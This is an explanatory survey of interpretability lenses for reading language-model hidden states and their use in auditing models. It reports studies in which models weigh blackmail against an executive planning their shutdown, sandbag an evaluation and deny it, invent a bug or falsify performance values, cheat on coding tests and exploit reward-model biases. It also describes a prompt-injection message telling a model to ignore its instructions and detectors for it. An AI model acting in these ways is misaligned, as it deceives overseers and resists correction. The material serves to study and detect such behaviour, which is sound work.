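Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether the vectors were necessary. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with CODI and with a similar method called Coconut. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any vectors, so nothing decoded from the vectors could explain how the models solved those puzzles. But the vectors mattered on school mathematics. There, the researchers looked for a complete correct solution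 among the top ten tokens at each vector, allowing numbers from the question to fill gaps. They found one for 65–93% of the right answers and 24–36% of the wrong ones. Solutions from other problems appeared only 2–8% of the time.

They also devised a check that works when nobody knows the right solution. If a vector seems to contain 8 because the model added 3 and 5, changing the 5 to a 6 in the prompt should change the readout to 9. They made three such changes for each step. For 67% of the correct answers from the Coconut version of GPT-2, every step passed all three tests. The Coconut version of Llama scored up to 49 percentage points lower, so a larger model trained in the same way may not be as readable.

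Longer chains are harder to read. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of the form

sₜ = sₜ₋₁xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the model has to compute 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 and then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves 39. In chains of two or three steps, the intermediates were readable. From four steps on, only the last one or two were.

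Liang and Pan's explanation is that the model can often discard earlier values. For example, multiplying by 10 turns both 3 and 8 into 30 (mod 50), so later steps don't depend on which one it was. If the modulus is prime, this happens only when the model multiplies by zero. With prime moduli, the readable steps largely disappeared and accuracy fell, which suggests that the model couldn't keep track of all the information it needed.

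Liang and Pan also found that a value can stay readable after it has stopped affecting the answer. In two-step chains, the intermediate value was readable at all six vectors. When they ran the model with a wrong second input, restoring the correct hidden states at the start of the vector sequence or at the first two vectors recovered accuracy, but restoring them at later vectors did not.

All these continuous-thought models learned from written solutions, which may be why their vectors decode easily into numbers. Cywinski et al. and Dilgren and Wiegreffe both warn that the logit lens may work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors without written solutions.

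### Right answers that don't reach the output

Sometimes the unwritten concept is the correct answer. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts with wrongly answered examples and found that middle layers could be more accurate than the last one, which they called overthinking. Belrose and colleagues found the same result in the tuned-lens experiment described earlier. The later layers may be following the false examples, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean the model abandons an answer it had settled on.

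Datta, Marreddy and colleagues reported a similar result without misleading examples (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, April 2026). They asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1". Yet linear probes could predict the correct count from the hidden state at the end of the word, with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The logit lens showed that the probability gap between the model's wrong answer and the correct one widened in the last layers. The researchers conclude that models often compute the right count but late layers then suppress it.

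The probes are weaker evidence for this conclusion than their accuracy suggests. A trained probe can predict the count from a hidden state that represents a word's spelling, even if the model never counts anything. The probes also did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so the count may fail to reach that position rather than being suppressed there.

The logit lens result also has a problem, because a widening gap between "1" and the correct count doesn't show that the model suppressed the correct count. The gap would widen even if "1" rose from 1% to 40% while the correct count stayed at 1%. The researchers also plotted the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive at the last layer. To show suppression, they would need to find the correct count ahead in an earlier layer, or show that removing a late component makes the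 model right more often. The patching results offer some support, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct answer, but the effect was small.

### What a missing readout means

A model may use information that never appears in the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this with passages whose lines all have a similar width. To continue such a passage, a model needs some measure of how long each line is. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks. They also applied a swap that replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties:

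| Task | Numbers in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
| Give the line's length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The results were similar for eleven passages. The model evidently tracks line length while it writes, but in a form that the Jacobian lens doesn't show and the swap doesn't affect. When the model is asked for the length, the lens shows the number, and the number affects the answer. Someone who looked only at the first task might have concluded that the model had no information about length.

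A word can also appear in the readout when the model doesn't use it for the task. With passages in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the author it gave, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

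The researchers then removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy fell to almost zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. The removal also did much less harm on GSM8K when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. The lens is therefore more likely to show steps that a model has to combine without writing them down than the routine processing behind fluent text.

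A concept may also be missing from the readout for simpler reasons. It may take several tokens to write, the layer may be too early for the lens, or the word may rank just below the part of the list one checks. To narrow down the cause, one can keep the text the same and add a question that requires the missing concept, as the researchers did with line length. If the concept then appears, the lens can show it, and the model may still have used it in another form during the original task. If it doesn't appear even when the model answers the new question correctly, one can't use the lens to rule out that concept in this model.

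## Using lens readouts to audit a model

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drives its answer. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites two examples: OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it, and other models used leaked test cases to solve coding problems without mentioning it. Auditors, who check models for unwanted behaviour, may therefore want evidence from the hidden states too. Unlike the researchers in the previous section, they usually don't know which concept to look for.

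### Detecting prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a model's input to override its instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such an attack changes how a prediction develops from layer to layer. They gave Pythia 12B prompts from nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer.

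"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" used the tuned lens to record the log probability of each answer option at every layer, and joined these into one list per prompt. For tasks with two options, it used the difference between their log probabilities. It then fitted two standard outlier detectors to lists from normal prompts only, with no examples of attacks. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how few splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. The local outlier factor compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are.

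The scores below are for the local outlier factor. Each is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The baseline measures how far a prompt's middle-layer hidden state is from those of normal prompts, without using a lens.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Model's accuracy without and with the attack |
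|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8%, 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5%, 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1%, 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40, 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3%, 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7%, 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5%, 62.6% |
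| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9%, 49.1% |

The tuned lens did worst on SciQ, where the model still answered most attacked questions correctly. (With the isolation forest, its lowest score was 0.59, on ARC-Easy.) The SciQ result makes sense because the detector uses only the probabilities of the answers, and a failed attack leaves them mostly unchanged. This explanation doesn't fit MC TACO, where the attack nearly destroyed the model's performance but the tuned lens scored only 0.68 and the baseline had a perfect score. The baseline did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks, so these results are better evidence that hidden states reveal an attack than that detecting it requires a lens. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the baseline uses one layer in detail and the lens summarises all of them.

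The experiment used one attack message and one model from 2023, and the detector needs a list of possible answers, which an agent reading web pages doesn't have. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead looked for signs that the model had recognised the attack, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Within those results, the Jacobian lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". The model didn't mention the results in its reply and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The readout offers a plausible reason for the omission, that the model had recognised the results as fake, but one transcript can't provide a detection rate to compare with the scores above.

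### Recovering a secret the model was trained to keep

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep secrets that the researchers knew, to measure how well different tools could recover those secrets. Some versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without ever writing it. Others answered as though the user were a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but refused to reveal them.

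A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It received a prompt, the audited model's reply and a general description of the secret. It had one guess, or five for the encoded instruction. The researchers compared its success rate with and without a tool's output. For the logit lens, this output was the list of top tokens at a chosen middle layer and position.

On ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings. Readouts from the original models, which had no secret, didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the improvement came from what training had added and not from words that the topic alone would suggest. The encoded instruction was a partial exception, because the original Llama could already decode some Base64.

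When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the lens still helped recover the user's gender and the encoded instruction, but prefilling, a simpler method, did much better. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. These methods recovered the gender and the instruction more than 90% of the time. Almost nothing recovered the secret word from direct questions, although prefilling worked better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

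Cywiński and colleagues explain that the lens did worse because a model can refuse a question without using the secret, which may then leave no trace in the hidden states. It is therefore better to read a model while it does something that requires the secret. Sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of features, helped too, but lists of tokens were more useful to the auditor than written descriptions of features.

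A planted secret can easily make a tool look better than it is. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, and tools that read hidden states were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. The final version added at least ten unrelated samples for every sample about the secret. Even so, each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, and a secret that emerges over a long training process may be harder to read.

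### Audits with the Jacobian lens

The most detailed case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's email. The model reads that an executive is having an affair and that he plans to shut the model down that day. While the model reads about the affair, the lens shows "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". When the model reads the announcement of the shutdown, the lens shows "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model replies, the readout includes "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

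Early in the prompt, the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised a test. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues erased the directions for 28 tokens, including "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", at every position and throughout the middle layers. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The representation of a test was therefore one reason why the model behaved well, but not the only one, because the model still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs.

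The words about leverage have no such support. They may be part of a plan or a summary of what any reader would notice in these emails. The model never attempted blackmail in the unaltered runs, so "leverage" in the readout poorly predicts what it will do.

The readouts from Claude Opus 4.6 are also only examples. In one case, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the decision and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. In another, the model edited a file to improve a performance score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In a third, the model silently corrected a tool's output, and in a fourth it treated a subagent's approval as a human's. The misbehaviour was visible in all four transcripts, so the readouts may help to explain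 it, but they don't show that a lens would have caught something a careful reader missed.

A more systematic test used a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. Those researchers fine-tuned it on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, then gave it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues gave the version from each stage 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten. When they made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that token, all three versions showed many of these words, while an ordinary model showed essentially none. No version showed them on prompts that didn't involve code, which fits with the misbehaviour being specific to coding.

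The words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat, so they can't distinguish a model that cheats from one that has only been trained on text about cheating. This result supports Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion to use the lens as a screening tool, since either finding would justify a closer look.

They also tested a model with a hidden aim. It had learned in training that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it secretly exploited them. Even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or when the logit lens was used on the misaligned model. But the researchers knew what to look for. Most of the other top words were harmless,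 such as "assistant" and "chat", so an auditor who didn't know about the hidden aim might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

Erasing directions can also show why a change in training worked. The team trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests nobody interrupted, but words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared more often in its readouts than before the training. One test used transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and then had to summarise its progress. On a scale where 0 means admitting the invention and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Erasing 176 directions related to ethics raised it to 0.22, while erasing them in the original model left its score at 0.25. On a second test, with role-play instructions that called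 for deception, erasing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

### False alarms

A concept can appear in the readout just because the prompt mentions it. When Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence, a topic or sum named elsewhere in the prompt reached the top of the readout in most trials. Telling the models not to think about it made little difference. A company email about fraud prevention may therefore put "fraud" in the readout of an honest model.

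Related words also tend to appear together in a readout. After a model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". If "fake", "fraud" and "trick" all appear at one position, they may reflect a single representation, so we shouldn't count them as three independent pieces of evidence.

The same word can appear in a readout for different reasons. "Fictional" may mean that the model has recognised a test, but it also ranked high when Sonnet 4.5 was playing a character, which Gurnee and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was keeping track of its departure from its usual persona. A readout also lists concepts without the relations between them, so when "threat" appears, the analyst has to infer who is threatening whom.

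Searching widely also makes it easy to find a striking word. Suppose we look for any of 28 words among the top 20 tokens, at 100 positions and 20 layers, in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If the readouts were random, we would expect about 22 hits. Real readouts aren't random, but the calculation shows why finding a word somewhere in a long transcript means little without a comparison. Published examples are usually the clearest ones. Cywiński and colleagues describe the readouts in one of their illustrations as cherry-picked, and in the blackmail case the researchers selected the positions of the readouts.

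In routine monitoring, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of normal prompts. Out of a million prompts, it will flag 950 attacks and 9,990 normal prompts, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

### Plans that don't appear

A lens readout that shows no sign of misbehaviour doesn't prove that the model is behaving well. Computation that has become routine may never appear in the lens, as the experiment with line lengths showed. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the same could be true of misbehaviour that training has reinforced often enough, and they don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

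The readout also holds few concepts at a time. As a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the top 25 at any one time, even counting all the middle layers together. A concept that was present at one position may be gone a few words later. Concepts also appeared much less often when the prompt described them as irrelevant to the task than when it merely mentioned them. This experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to keep a concept out of the readout while still using it.

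A more basic limit is that the Jacobian lens has only one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can show "blackmail" only as "black", and "prompt injection" only as two separate words. Searching for "blackmail" will therefore find nothing, and searching for "black" will also find mentions of the colour. On 126 questions with unspoken intermediates of one to four tokens, the lens did well on single-token intermediates and much worse as they got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

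### Lenses for longer words and phrases

Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways round this limit. The template lens gives a direction to each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens they have. To build the direction for a word w, they:

1. Ask Claude to write short, varied passages that would naturally continue with w but don't contain it.
2. Run the model on these passages and average the hidden states at the last position, which gives μ_w for each layer.
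3. Subtract μ, the average over all words, and correct for how much the hidden states normally vary:

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The correction gives less weight to directions that vary a lot regardless of the next word. A word's score is the dot product of t_w and the hidden state.

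In the blackmail test, this lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word. Its success rate on the 126 questions stayed roughly constant as the intermediates got longer, though for single tokens it was slightly lower than the Jacobian lens's rate. Swaps also worked. When the researchers replaced "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model gave the composer's nationality as German instead of Russian.

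The template lens has some of the tuned lens's faults, because it too learns from what comes next. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. At the last layer, where prediction should be easiest, the word the model went on to write was in the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. A small group of words also ranked high on many transcripts where they made no sense. An auditor could mistake such a word for a finding, and the researchers dealt with the problem by removing these words from the vocabulary. Computing each direction takes a few hundred runs of the model, and someone has to choose the words in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B that also covers phrases such as "ice cream".

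The oracle lens describes a hidden state in phrases, without needing a list of words. An additional model learns to convert any phrase into a template direction. The researchers then freeze that model and use reinforcement learning to train another, the oracle, to propose phrases whose directions add up to approximately the hidden state. In the blackmail test, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". An analyst has to infer less from phrases like these than from "black" and "leverage".

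On average, though, its phrases account for only 31% of the variance in the hidden states, after the same kind of correction as in the template lens. It also requires training two models, and the researchers tested it only on Haiku 4.5. A model that writes fluent phrases may add details that aren't in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues suspect this happens less than with similar methods, because the oracle can't adjust the model that converts its phrases into directions, but they don't report measuring it. Two of their nine published examples are the best of five attempts.

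### An audit sequence

Most of the errors above are easier to avoid if we decide what to look for before running the lens, such as signs that a model that manages email would consider blackmail.

1. **Question the model first.** Ask it directly, then prefill the start of a confession. This costs little, and prefilling beat the lens at recovering two of the three kinds of secret.

2. **Fix the search words.** Write down the claim, then list the words that would support it, including synonyms, translations and first tokens such as "black". Choose them using different transcripts from the ones under test. Fix the layers, the positions and the number of top tokens to check as well.

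3. **Write the control prompts.** One could keep the affair but remove the shutdown, so that the model has nothing to gain from blackmail. Another could ask for a summary of a news story about blackmail, which tests the effect of mentioning it. If an earlier version of the model is available, run all the prompts on that too.

4. **Check that the lens can show the concept.** Ask the model a question whose answer requires it, as in the experiment with line lengths, or use a model with a planted secret.

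5. **Compare the readouts blind.** Whoever judges them shouldn't know which come from controls. Use half of the controls to set the threshold for an alarm and the other half to measure how often false alarms occur. Even if there are none in 100 independent controls, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

6. **Intervene.** Erase the directions for the search words, and in separate runs erase the same number of unrelated directions. Run each version many times and count what the model does. *J-Space* also asks for evidence that the same representation works across different contexts, so repeat the test with a different company, secret and threat.

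7. **Report every search word.** Include the ones that never appeared and the readouts that made no sense. If an unexpected word looks important, treat it as a new hypothesis and test it on new prompts.
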